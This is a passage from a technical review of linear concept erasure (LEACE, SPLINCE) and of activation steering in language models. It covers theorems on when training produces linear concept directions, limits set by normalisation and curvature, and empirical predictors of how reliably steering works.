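LEACE minimises the total change, but it can still remove information that a particular task uses. It also removes a direction completely even if that direction correlates only weakly with the concept. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the concept to erase is a vector containing an exact copy of one of a representation's four factors and noisy copies of the other three. Two of the factors have a correlation of only 0.3 with their copies, but exact linear erasure removes all four. The paper's alternative removes only directions whose correlation exceeds a threshold, so it does not guarantee guardedness.

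Keeping one direction while erasing another has a geometric price. Let u and v be unit vectors with inner product ρ, and suppose a linear map R satisfies Ru = u and Rv = 0. The vector u − ρv has length √(1 − ρ²), and R sends it to u, which has length 1. Some vectors must therefore grow by a factor of at least

1/√(1 − ρ²).

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) proves this bound and shows that some map attains it. The factor is 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99, so small errors along the stretched directions grow by the same factor. At ρ = 1 or −1, the two requirements contradict each other.

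One experiment tested the extreme case, in which features A and B point in exactly opposite directions, using small networks that store 16 features in four dimensions. Detection was measured by AUROC, the probability that a random input with the feature scores higher than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. LEACE reduced detection of B from 0.853 to 0.502 but more than doubled the squared error on A, from 0.020 to 0.044. Training only B's output to stay inactive reduced detection to 0.504 and left the error on A unchanged. But this training only hid the concept, since restoring a single bias raised detection to 0.820.

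When the directions differ, an edit can protect a chosen task exactly in one respect. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second constraint to LEACE. For a task label Y, they require

R Cov(h, Z) = 0 and R Cov(h, Y) = Cov(h, Y),

and choose the matrix with the smallest mean squared change. The method is now called SPLINCE. A solution exists if no direction in whitened space covaries with both the concept and the task in such a way that the two constraints conflict, which for two binary labels means that their covariances with h are not parallel.

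In the two-dimensional example, suppose the covariance with the task points along (1, 1). LEACE changes its direction to (0.5, 1). SPLINCE preserves the covariance by mapping (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), but its mean squared change is 2, compared with 1.75 for LEACE.

A second theorem limits when this helps. If someone fits a new linear classifier to the edited data without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), and the loss has a unique minimiser, then all projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions. In the example, LEACE, SPLINCE and orthogonal projection all produce multiples of x₂, and a classifier can rescale its weights to compensate. The choice of projection matters when there is a penalty on the weights, or when the layers that take the representation as input stay fixed, as in most language models.

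Holstege and colleagues tested fixed models on the choice between "he" and "she" after prompts about a profession. They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as the association of plumbers with men, while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". The table gives the factor by which the odds of "he" are multiplied for each one-unit increase in a stereotype score or a factual score. A factor of 1 means the score has no influence.

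| Model and score | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B, factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B, stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B, factual | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B, stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

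All three edits leave only a small stereotype effect, in the opposite direction. SPLINCE retains the most factual influence, but it strengthens that influence by more than half in the Llama 2 models and weakens it in Llama 3. Preserving the covariance exactly therefore does not guarantee that the model's behaviour is preserved. The SPLINCE paper gives no theory of when the constraint improves performance on a task, and it reports that the method sometimes fails at middle layers.

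Another approach is to separate the concepts before erasing one. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measure interference as the share of one concept's readability that is lost when LEACE erases another. They train a transformation to reduce this interference, then apply existing erasure methods. Accuracy in the worst-performing combination of task and concept rose by about 22 percentage points on average, with similar leakage. This result is purely empirical.

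### Leakage within task classes

The refitted profession classifier left a gap between women and men in the same profession. He and colleagues prove that some such gap is unavoidable whenever the task and the concept are associated and the task remains linearly readable.

Let Y be a binary task label, such as a diagnosis, with P(Y = 1) = q. In the edited representation, let μ₀ and μ₁ be the means of the two task classes, and c₀ and c₁ the covariances with the concept inside each class. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of each class that have the concept. The law of total covariance gives

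Cov(h′, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Guardedness makes the left-hand side zero. If both the shares and the task means differ, the last term is nonzero, so c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero. Some linear function of the representation must then have different averages for inputs that share a task label but differ in the concept.

The effect can be large. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and 80% of those with it have had a certain treatment, compared with 20% of the others. If a linear score averages 1 higher for patients with the disease, the last term, which is the covariance due to diagnosis, is 0.25 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.15. The average covariance within the classes must be −0.15 to cancel it. The variance of the treatment label within each class is 0.16, so treated patients must score 0.94 lower, averaged over the two classes, than untreated patients with the same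 diagnosis.

SPLINCE cannot avoid this, since it is designed to preserve the difference between the task means. Full statistical independence does not avoid it either. If h′ is independent of the concept but still informative about an associated task, anyone who knows the task label can learn something about the concept from h′.

As an alternative, He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, which sets c₀ and c₁ to zero and removes at most two directions. It leaves in whatever the task label reveals about the concept, so it does not guarantee guardedness over the whole population. They tested it on 19,237 chest radiographs, with detecting a collapsed lung as the task and the presence of a chest tube as the concept. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table reports AUROC on held-out patients for representations from RAD-DINO,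 a model trained on radiographs.

| Prediction | No edit | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube among images with the same diagnosis, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Chest tube among images with the same diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

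LEACE made it much harder for a linear classifier to diagnose a collapsed lung, especially in patients with a tube, as the algebra predicts. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it gave no better protection than the task-conditional version.

Part of the linear leakage on held-out patients comes from estimation error. To isolate the part the theorem makes unavoidable, the researchers fitted LEACE to the same representations they attacked, so that guardedness held exactly. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis then reached 0.564 in one class and 0.530 in the other, while the task-conditional edit reduced both to about 0.5. For this dataset, the unavoidable linear leakage was real but small, and nonlinear attackers were the greater threat.

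The same was true of face images. With four image models and 85 attribute pairs from the CelebA dataset, linear attackers reached only 0.54 to 0.55 on new data after LEACE, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90 without knowing the task label. Task-conditional LEACE reduced the harm to linear classifiers mainly where the two attributes were strongly associated. Over all 85 pairs, most of them weakly associated, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

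## Whether training produces the linear structure the theorems assume

The erasure theorems hold for almost any representation, but the intervention theorem requires all counterfactual pairs for a concept to differ along one ray. A language model's design does not force its word vectors into this arrangement, and the vectors start out random, so any such structure must come from training. Several groups have proved that training produces it in simplified settings.

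### A model of language with hidden binary concepts

Jiang and colleagues represent language with the latent conditional model. Its hidden state consists of m binary concepts, and each of the 2ᵐ combinations of values corresponds to exactly one word. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next word is "king" or "queen". Concepts may depend on one another, and a graph represents the direct dependencies.

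The learner has a free vector g(c) for each word and a free vector f(d) for each pattern d of fixed and open concepts. It fits softmax probabilities to the data. The model therefore includes the last step of a language model but none of the layers that compute an embedding from text.

One way to derive parallel differences uses the log-odds. Let Δ be the difference between the two word vectors of a counterfactual pair for some concept. Suppose that in every context d that leaves this concept open, the learned log-odds f(d) · Δ are the same constant for every pair. Then all the differences have the same inner product with each of these context embeddings f(d), so they have the same projection onto the space that the embeddings span. This result holds exactly, without taking a limit, but it does not constrain the parts of the differences outside that space.

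Independence between the concepts is not quite enough to guarantee the condition, although Jiang and colleagues state that it is. If a context requires a royal word, "man" and "woman" both have a true probability of zero, so the data do not determine the odds between them. A softmax gives each word a small positive probability, and a model could fit the data closely with almost any ratio between the two.

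The conclusion is weaker when concepts depend on one another. By a similar theorem, the projected differences for a concept with k direct neighbours in the graph lie in a subspace of at most 2ᵏ dimensions. With three neighbours, the subspace can have up to eight dimensions instead of one.

### The bias of gradient descent

The second argument makes use of the zero probabilities. A context that fixes gender as female rules out "king", so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" should be infinite, and training can only keep increasing them. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the problem. They take one context that fixes the concept at 1, with embedding f₁, and one that fixes it at 0, with embedding f₀, and minimise the sum over all pairs of

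exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀).

If the embeddings stay fixed, every pair gives the same classification problem of finding a vector whose inner product is positive with f₁ and negative with f₀. An earlier result shows that gradient descent on this kind of loss converges in direction to the separator with the widest margin. Since that separator is the same for every pair, the cosine between any two differences tends to 1. The theorem requires only that f₁ and f₀ differ, but the argument fails if they are positive multiples of each other, because no vector can then separate them.

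Convergence can be extremely slow. Suppose f₁ = (1, 0) and f₀ = (−1, 0), and two word differences start at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Training changes only their first coordinates, which both grow as log(1 + 2t), where t is the number of steps times the step size. The cosine between the differences reaches 0.9 at t = 39 and 0.99 at about t = 670,000, but 0.999 only at about t = 10¹⁹.

The limit also depends on the zero probabilities being exact. If the wrong word appeared 1% of the time, the first coordinate would stop growing at log 99, or about 4.6, and the cosine would stop rising at 0.91. The theorem does not include weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Weight decay would gradually remove the leftover second coordinates, bringing the cosine closer to 1.

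Another theorem covers the case where the embeddings and word vectors are trained together, starting from mutually orthogonal vectors of equal length. In the limit, the word differences align with one another and with f₁ − f₀. The direction they share is then also the direction to add for steering, which may help explain why the Euclidean dot product did almost as well as the causal inner product on LLaMA-2.

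Jiang and colleagues also derive the orthogonality that steering needs. If two concepts are unconnected in the graph, a context that fixes one does not change the odds of the other. In a model that has learned the relevant probabilities exactly, fixing one concept therefore changes the embedding in a direction orthogonal to the other concept's word differences.

### Simulations and LLaMA-2

To test the theory, the researchers generated random graphs of three to seven concepts, with conditional probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, and trained vectors with as many dimensions as there were concepts. The average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97 among word vectors, among embeddings, and between the two. This result favours the explanation based on gradient descent, because many of the concepts depended on one another and the log-odds argument alone would have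 allowed a concept's difference vectors to span several dimensions. Linear structure also appeared when the training data lacked some words or contexts.

Real vocabularies have far fewer words than they would need to cover every combination of concepts. Seven binary concepts need 128 words, but the 27 that Park and colleagues tested on LLaMA-2 would need about 134 million, and LLaMA-2 has only about 32,000 tokens.

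Jiang and colleagues compared context directions with word directions in LLaMA-2. To get the context directions, they took pairs of book passages with the same content in two languages and averaged the differences between their embeddings. The French-to-Spanish direction aligned better with related word directions than with unrelated ones, as the theory predicts, though the cosine similarities were lower than in the simulations. Because the experiment examined only a finished model, it cannot show that gradient descent caused the alignment.

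### How parallelism grows during training

Yang and colleagues solve the full training dynamics of a small network and find that the differences can fail to be parallel even after infinitely long training. In this network, one linear map takes the input to a hidden vector, and a second, the readout, takes that vector to the output. Training minimises squared error plus a penalty on the readout's weights. The inputs fall into four equal classes, one for each combination of two shapes and two colours.

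Two assumptions make the equations solvable. The readout is always the best one for the current hidden layer, and the data have a symmetry that splits them into separate components, including one for shape, one for colour and one for the interaction between them. The abstraction score for shape, which is the cosine between the shape differences for red and blue, is then

(1 − ν) / (1 + ν),

where ν is the strength of the interaction divided by that of shape in the hidden layer. The strength λ of each component changes at the rate

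dλ/dt = 2γλ s_x s_y / (1 + γλ)²,

where s_x and s_y are the component's strengths in the inputs and the targets, and γ is larger when the penalty is weaker.

While λ is small, it grows exponentially. If shape has the larger product s_x s_y, it pulls ahead of the interaction and the score rises. Once λ is large, it grows only as the square root of time, and the interaction partly catches up. The score then settles at

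(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)),

where ν_x and ν_y are the values of ν for the inputs and the targets. For example, if the inputs have a score of 0.6 and the targets 0.92, the hidden layer ends at 0.81. It ends at 1 only if the interaction is missing from the inputs or from the targets. This agrees with the limit of Jiang and colleagues, whose simplified problem gives every pair the same target and so has no interaction.

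Several other factors affect the score:

- **Initial weights.** Smaller initial weights bring the peak closer to 1 and make it last longer. With very large ones, the score never rises above its final value.
- **Depth.** Extra layers move the final score towards that of the targets. With ten hidden layers instead of one, the 0.81 in the example becomes 0.91.
- **Nonlinearity.** In infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues prove for two families of nonlinear functions that applying the function never raises a positive score. One family includes ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a balanced version of the problem, a ReLU network can end below 1 even when the targets contain no interaction, if the interaction is stronger than shape in the inputs.

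Results in small image networks matched the predicted direction, though the theory does not give their exact values. Larger initial weights lowered the peak score, and greater depth raised the final score. In another network, the score rose, fell and levelled off well below 1.

The targets are a particular concern for language models. A network that must report shape and colour separately has targets without interaction. This is consistent with *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, in which Johnston and Fusi (2023) found that training on several tasks produces parallel differences. Next-word prediction has a single target, drawn from a distribution over many words, and Yang and colleagues note that the interaction in this target may not be negligible.

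### Inferring linear structure from generalisation

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) derive linear structure from a model's ability to generalize. They assume that gradient descent trains linear classifiers on only some combinations of k binary concepts, such as one starting combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. They also assume that the classifiers label every unseen combination correctly and give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set is used. Under these assumptions, each representation must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the difference between the vectors for a concept's two values must be orthogonal to the corresponding difference for every other concept.

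The theorem shows that ideal generalisation requires linear structure, but not that training achieves either. Uselis and colleagues found partial linear structure in the image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, and the models with more linear structure generalised better to unseen combinations. They also cite evidence that such models often fail on unusual combinations of familiar things, so the theorem's premise of ideal generalisation does not hold exactly for these models.

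### Why word statistics produce lines and circles

Theories of word vectors suggest a source for linear structure in the text itself. In the model of Korchinski and Bahri, each binary attribute independently multiplies the probability that two words occur together. The logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio is therefore a sum with one term per attribute:

log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] = Σₖ log Pₖ(aᵢₖ, aⱼₖ),

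where aᵢₖ is the value of attribute k for word i. Replacing "king" with "queen" changes only the gender term, and replacing "man" with "woman" changes it by the same amount for every companion word j. If the inner products of the word vectors reproduce these logarithms, the two differences must be equal.

If the vectors reproduce the ratios themselves instead of their logarithms, the attributes multiply and the analogy is no longer exact. It is nearly exact only when the attributes have weak effects of similar size and the vectors have few dimensions. The main theorem in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) likewise assumes that the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence statistics without error.

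The same mechanism can produce shapes other than lines. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses the months as an example. If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table are sine and cosine waves. These waves become coordinates of the word vectors, and each pair of waves with the same frequency places the months on a circle.

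In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) tested their theory on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The distance between two months in the calendar explained 87% of the variation in how often they occurred together. The months' predicted positions matched their actual ones with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the month labels. The theory extends to other symmetries, such as those among the chords in Bach's chorales.

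If the months lie on a perfect circle, no single direction represents "one month later". The step from January to February is at right angles to the step from April to May, and opposite to the step from July to August. Moving every month forward therefore requires a rotation, which can't be done by adding a fixed vector. A fixed vector can still favour one month by pointing from the centre of the circle towards it.

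In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched language models for irreducible features, which no rotation and shift can split into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. They found circular features representing days of the week and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. By editing the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they showed that these models use them to calculate with days and months, such as counting forward from a given weekday.

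Engels and colleagues still call these features linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. A linear probe can read them, and erasure can remove the whole plane. The circles show that training does not give every concept with an obvious order a single direction, but they come from hidden layers, so they do not directly contradict the premise about word vectors at the last layer. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists further exceptions, including numbers arranged in a spiral and a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers.

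### Frequent and rare facts

Frequency in the training data also matters. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as country to largest city in GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, older models with public training data. They used eight examples per relation to estimate an affine map from the subject's middle-layer representation to the last-layer vector that predicts the object. They then used the map to edit subject representations and measured how often the model's answer changed to the intended one.

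The success rate correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often subjects and objects occurred together in training. It averaged above 90% for relations whose pairs had co-occurred at least about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training data, 2,000 in GPT-J's and 4,000 in OLMo-1B's. Relations that passed the threshold early in training usually had good maps by then, so approximate linearity does not require near-infinite training.

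Below the thresholds, maps often failed, though some relations still had good ones. A star and its constellation co-occurred only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few examples, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. A model can therefore answer correctly about a relation without representing it in this linear form.

These results are correlations, and an affine map is a weaker structure than a concept direction because it can stretch and rotate the subject's vector. A concept direction requires the map to add a vector in the same direction to every subject, though its length may vary. Linear structure may not require a pair to occur together often. Korchinski and Bahri explain why analogies still hold after the pairs that express them are removed from the text, and Karkada and colleagues found that the months' vectors still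 form a circle when no sentence contains two months. Gender and season affect how a word occurs with many others, which can make up for the missing pairs. Few other words indicate which constellation a star belongs to, which may be why linear structure is weaker for rare facts.

### What the proofs assume and where real models differ

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Where real language models differ |
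|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, log-odds | Binary concepts, a word for every combination, a free vector for every context, constant log-odds | Exactly equal differences within a subspace | Most combinations have no word, and odds vary with context |
| Jiang and colleagues, gradient descent | The same data model, two contexts, wrong words with probability zero, infinite training | Cosine tends to 1 | Training is finite, few words are impossible, and a shared network computes all embeddings |
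| Yang and colleagues, linear network | Two binary concepts, symmetric data, squared error, optimal readout | Exact course of the score, which can end below 1 | Layers are nonlinear, the loss is cross-entropy, and concepts are numerous and uneven |
| Korchinski and Bahri | Independent binary attributes, vectors that reproduce log co-occurrence | Exact analogies | Attributes interact, and models learn more than pair statistics |
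| Karkada and colleagues, months | Co-occurrence depends only on distance, enough dimensions | Exact waves and circles | The symmetry is approximate, and models learn more than pair statistics |
| Uselis and colleagues | Binary concepts, linear classifiers, perfect and stable generalisation | Exactly linear, orthogonal structure | Generalisation is imperfect and depends on the training data |

None of these proofs covers a transformer trained on ordinary text, so training does not guarantee the premise of the intervention theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues' argument implies that exactly parallel differences have probability zero after any finite amount of training.

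Training makes approximately parallel differences likely for some concepts, especially binary ones that are common in the training data and affect the surrounding words in much the same way wherever they occur, such as gender, plurals and verb forms. The leave-one-out tests on LLaMA-2 found shared directions for such concepts. The evidence gives much less reason to expect a single direction for rare facts and cyclic concepts.

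## From the last layer to the layers where steering is done

The intervention theorem covers only the last layer, even where word differences are nearly parallel. Most people who steer a model add their vector many layers earlier, and the layers in between can change the vector's effect.

### Where steering works best

Lee and colleagues collect the evidence on how layers differ. For sentiment, removing toxic language and political perspective, both probing accuracy and steering effect peaked in the middle of the network and declined towards the end. A study of six behaviours, including hallucination, sycophancy and refusal, had its best results at layer 15 of 28. Most of the nonlinear representations in the survey, such as numbers arranged in a spiral, came from the last layer, which is the only layer where the theory gives a reason to expect linear representations. Why concepts should be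 more linear in the middle layers is an open problem, although there is a proposed explanation for why those layers often give better representations in general.

A failed probe can also mean that the researcher chose the wrong concept. In a small network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for "black" versus "white" pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" versus "yours" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

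Many papers cite the last-layer theorems to justify linear methods at other layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that the theorems do not support this choice of method, but that those papers' experimental findings are still valid as observations about particular models.

### A linear approximation at any layer

Fix a context, a layer and a token position, and let h be the vector there. If the vectors at all other positions at that layer stay fixed, the last-layer embedding λ is a function of h alone. Wherever this function is smooth,

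λ(h + av) = λ(h) + aJv + a remainder that grows as a²,

where J is again the Jacobian of λ with respect to h. To first order, adding av in the middle of the network is therefore the same as adding aJv at the end. The intervention theorem then applies to Jv, which must satisfy (Jv) · γ̄_W > 0 for the target concept and (Jv) · γ̄_Z = 0 for each protected one.

This weakens the theorem in two ways. J depends on h, so a vector that meets the conditions in one context may violate them in another. The remainder can also exceed the linear term when a is large.

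The appendix to *RealControlBench* bounds the remainder. Let g(h) be any smooth score computed from the output, such as the log-odds of "queen" against "king", and let M be an upper limit on its curvature along the path from h to h + av. Then

|g(h + av) − g(h) − a∇g(h) · v| ≤ ½Ma²‖v‖².

For log-odds at the last layer, M is zero and the gradient ∇g is the difference between the two word vectors, which recovers the exact theory.

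The appendix also bounds what the best edit can achieve. Suppose the edit has length B and must leave certain protected scores unchanged to first order. Let H be the length of the part of the target's gradient that is orthogonal to the protected scores' gradients. The best such edit raises the target by at least

BH − ½MB²,

provided that M limits the curvature everywhere within distance B. This is positive only if B is less than 2H/M. With a single protected score, H equals the length of the target's gradient times the sine of the angle between the two gradients, so little usable effect remains when they nearly coincide.

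For example, let H = 2 and M = 0.5, and suppose the same M limits the curvature of a protected score. An edit of length 1 raises the target by at least 1.75 and shifts the protected score by at most 0.25. At length 4, the guaranteed gain reaches its maximum of 4, but the protected score may also shift by as much as 4, so the guarantee is useful only for edits well below that length.

M is hard to obtain because it must hold throughout the region, and measuring curvature at individual points does not establish that. The result also covers only one edit at one position in one context. The appendix gives no error bound for using the same vector across contexts, and it does not model edits repeated at every new token, which the benchmark's own experiments use.

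### How far the linear term can be trusted

The LessWrong post *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* replaces the unknown M with three numbers that anyone can compute from the model. They are the slope s, the curvature κ and the third derivative τ of the next-token loss along the steering direction. The post defines a validity radius, the strength α at which the higher-order terms reach a chosen fraction ε of the linear one:

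½|κ|α² + ⅙|τ|α³ = ε|s|α.

Dividing by α leaves a quadratic equation, so the radius has a closed form. This formula omits all terms beyond the cubic, so it is an estimate and does not bound the real model's error.

The author tested it on eight models with between 130 million and 3 billion parameters, including two Mamba models, which are not transformers. Each model received 120 inputs and directions from seven methods, plus random directions. In the cases where the radius could be measured, it correlated with the predicted radius at 0.49 to 0.80. At strength 1 and the default tolerance of ε = 0.5, the effect was no longer close to linear on 52–100% of inputs, depending on the model, layer and method, with a median of 92%.

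These failure rates do not measure how often steering goes wrong, because the higher-order terms can exceed half the linear term without reversing the effect. More importantly, the loss is curved even at the last layer, where log-odds are exactly linear. If the right word has an even chance against one alternative, adding 3 to its log-odds lowers the loss by 0.64, less than half of the 1.5 that the slope predicts. That edit would fail the post's test even though it conforms to the intervention theorem. Testing the theorem at middle layers would require measuring log-odds within counterfactual pairs.

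Azizi and colleagues avoid some of the curvature by computing the directions along which the loss curves most sharply and projecting them out of the steering vector. They prove that the curvature along the resulting vector is at most that of the sharpest remaining direction. In their experiments, this bound was 1.7 to 12 times lower than the sharpest curvature overall, with a median of 4. If the slope stayed the same and the lower curvature held along the whole path, a fourfold reduction would allow an edit four times as strong for the same relative error. Their theorem applies at strength 1, and they rely on experiments for stronger edits.

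### What normalisation changes

The term "last layer" is ambiguous because most current language models normalise the final vector before multiplying it with the word vectors. They divide it by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiply each coordinate by a fixed weight. The softmax theorems hold for a steering vector added after this step, but steering code usually adds it before.

The difference can be worked out exactly. Absorb the fixed weights into the word vectors, and let δ be the resulting difference between two words and d the number of dimensions. After the edit, the log-odds between the words are

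√d (h + av) · δ / ‖h + av‖.

If v · δ = 0, steering changes the denominator but not the numerator. For example, if v is orthogonal to h and the edit is as long as h, the length grows by a factor of √2 and protected log-odds of 2 fall to 1.41. Steering thus pulls the protected odds towards even without reversing them, although a vector that partly cancels h can push them further from even at first. As steering gets stronger, the target log-odds level off at √d v · δ / ‖v‖ in every context, which agrees with the strong-steering limit of Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

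In the middle of a transformer, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the edit av reaches the end of the network unchanged, along with the later layers' responses to it. Those layers also normalise their inputs, so their responses depend on the length of the edit relative to that of h. *RealControlBench* expresses steering strength as this ratio. In its instruction-following task, the best strengths for the four methods that add one vector to a layer's output were between 0.5 and 1.5. Edits this large are far from infinitesimal, so there is little reason to expect an expansion around h to describe their effects accurately.

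### Agreement among differences as a predictor

The theory predicts that one vector should steer a concept reliably if the concept's differences are nearly parallel, but not if they point in different directions. Researchers can test this at any layer.

Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports this pattern for Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was also more reliable when the vector's direction separated positive from negative examples more clearly. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates the model's representation of the behaviour.

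*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends the test to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. It measures steerability by how fast the log-odds of the desired answer rise with steering strength, averaged over test questions. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the average difference between the two classes divided by the total variance within them. This ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76 overall. The average cosine between individual differences and the steering vector correlated with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model.

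Part of the first correlation may come simply from the vector's length. A longer average difference raises the ratio and, unless the experimenter rescales the vector, also makes each unit of strength change the activations more. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the cosine does not depend on it and predicts nearly as well.

To find out what these measures track, the researchers built artificial data with a known true concept direction. Both measures correlated strongly with how closely the computed vector matched that direction (0.91 and 0.90). The measures were only weakly related to the number of other active features and unrelated to how much the features overlapped. This suggests that many failures come from a poor estimate of the direction, but the researchers assumed that a true direction exists when they built the data.

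### Alignment with the output

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, by Jayadev Billa, tests how closely an earlier layer resembles the last one. It applies the model's final normalisation and word vectors to the earlier layer's representation. The layer's linear accessibility is the share of cases in which the correct next word then scores highest.

Billa built families of prompts with two possible answers, balanced groups and a fixed template. Across 24 such families, a concept's highest accessibility at any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. A place's continent had an accessibility of about 0.7, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 on Llama-8B. Concepts related to odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed their probabilities by less than 0.01. The controls mattered, since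 the correlation across five less uniform families was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

The results complicate the preference for middle layers. On Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, accessibility was zero up to layer 15 for all five broader families and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering prompts about London towards "Paris" worked at layer 22 but had no effect at middle layers. Yet a refusal vector worked at the middle layer of a small Llama model. A plausible reason is that a factual completion needs only the right next word, while refusal shapes a whole reply and leaves more for later layers to compute.

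Billa explains the correlation by treating the output step C, normalisation followed by multiplication with the word vectors, as roughly additive, so that C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d) for a hidden state h and a steering vector d. This approximation cannot give the right size for the effect, because normalisation gives d the same length however small it was, so C(d) does not shrink with d. It can still indicate which words d favours, and C(d) for the target word correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84.

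Accessibility also doesn't distinguish a nonlinear encoding from a linear one in different coordinates. For geography, a small trained network recovered every answer at the best layer, while the model's own output step recovered only 28%. Billa calls such concepts nonlinearly encoded, but the later layers might only rotate the concept into place. In that case, a linear map could read it, and a vector adjusted for the rotation might steer it. Learned linear corrections made concepts accessible two to five layers earlier but didn't close the gap, so both explanations are probably partly right.

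A sparse autoencoder is a shallow network that learns to rebuild a layer's vectors as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that features with many near neighbours in the dictionary need less steering strength to produce a given behaviour. The rank correlation between the two was as strong as −0.55 on Gemma 2 models but only −0.27 on Llama 3.1 8B. The proposed explanation is that steering such a feature also activates its neighbours, some of which promote the same behaviour. If so, these features are easy to steer because the edit is not selective, and success on the target is not evidence for the theorem's other claim, that unrelated concepts stay fixed.

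### Why one vector works on some inputs only

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* attributes uneven results to overlap between concepts. It begins with three concepts, each of which flips the sign of one coordinate (x, y or z) in three-dimensional space. Each can change without the others, so they are causally separable. A model that represents them in two dimensions has no causal inner product, because that would require three mutually orthogonal directions and a plane has at most two.

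Under the hypothesis, concepts therefore still have directions, but these directions can overlap. Suppose an input has representation r, and a fluent answer that expresses the target concept has representation r_c. The difference r_c − r is a weighted sum of many concept vectors, and its direction gives the central axis of an imaginary cylinder around that input. A two-dimensional "normal plane" summarises the parts of the concept vectors that are perpendicular to this axis.

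A steering vector computed from other examples will usually deviate from this input's axis. According to the hypothesis, if the deviation favours the target over competing concepts, it lies in a sensitive sector of the plane and the concept appears at low strength. In other sectors, the concept appears only at higher strength or not at all. The axis is enough to predict the size of the deviation's effect (Theorem 4.1), but not which sectors are sensitive, because with more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis (Theorem 4.3).

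The experiments covered 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat, at two layers each, with a language model judging the outputs. When the researchers shrank the perpendicular part of the steering vector, the concept emerged only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. Across pairs of inputs with the same target concept, the similarity of their axes was almost uncorrelated with the similarity of the steering strengths they needed (correlation −0.034).

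The trade-off between strength and coherence is useful evidence, but much of the rest also fits simpler explanations. The perpendicular parts of the concept vectors cancel by definition, because the vectors' sum lies along the axis. Sectors should appear with any smooth loss function, because to first order, moving away from the axis lowers the loss in half of the directions and raises it in the other half. The correlation would also be missing if the strength an input needs depended on its gradient or on how improbable the concept was to begin with.

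At the last layer, a vector shifts a pair's log-odds equally in every context, however many concepts overlap, so overlap between concepts cannot be the whole cause either. The shift can vary between inputs only if something between the edit and the output is nonlinear. In the linear approximation, the effect on one input is about a∇g(h) · v. Because the gradient differs between inputs, a fixed v can make an acute angle with some gradients and an obtuse angle with others, which gives effects of opposite signs.

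### Straight and curved paths

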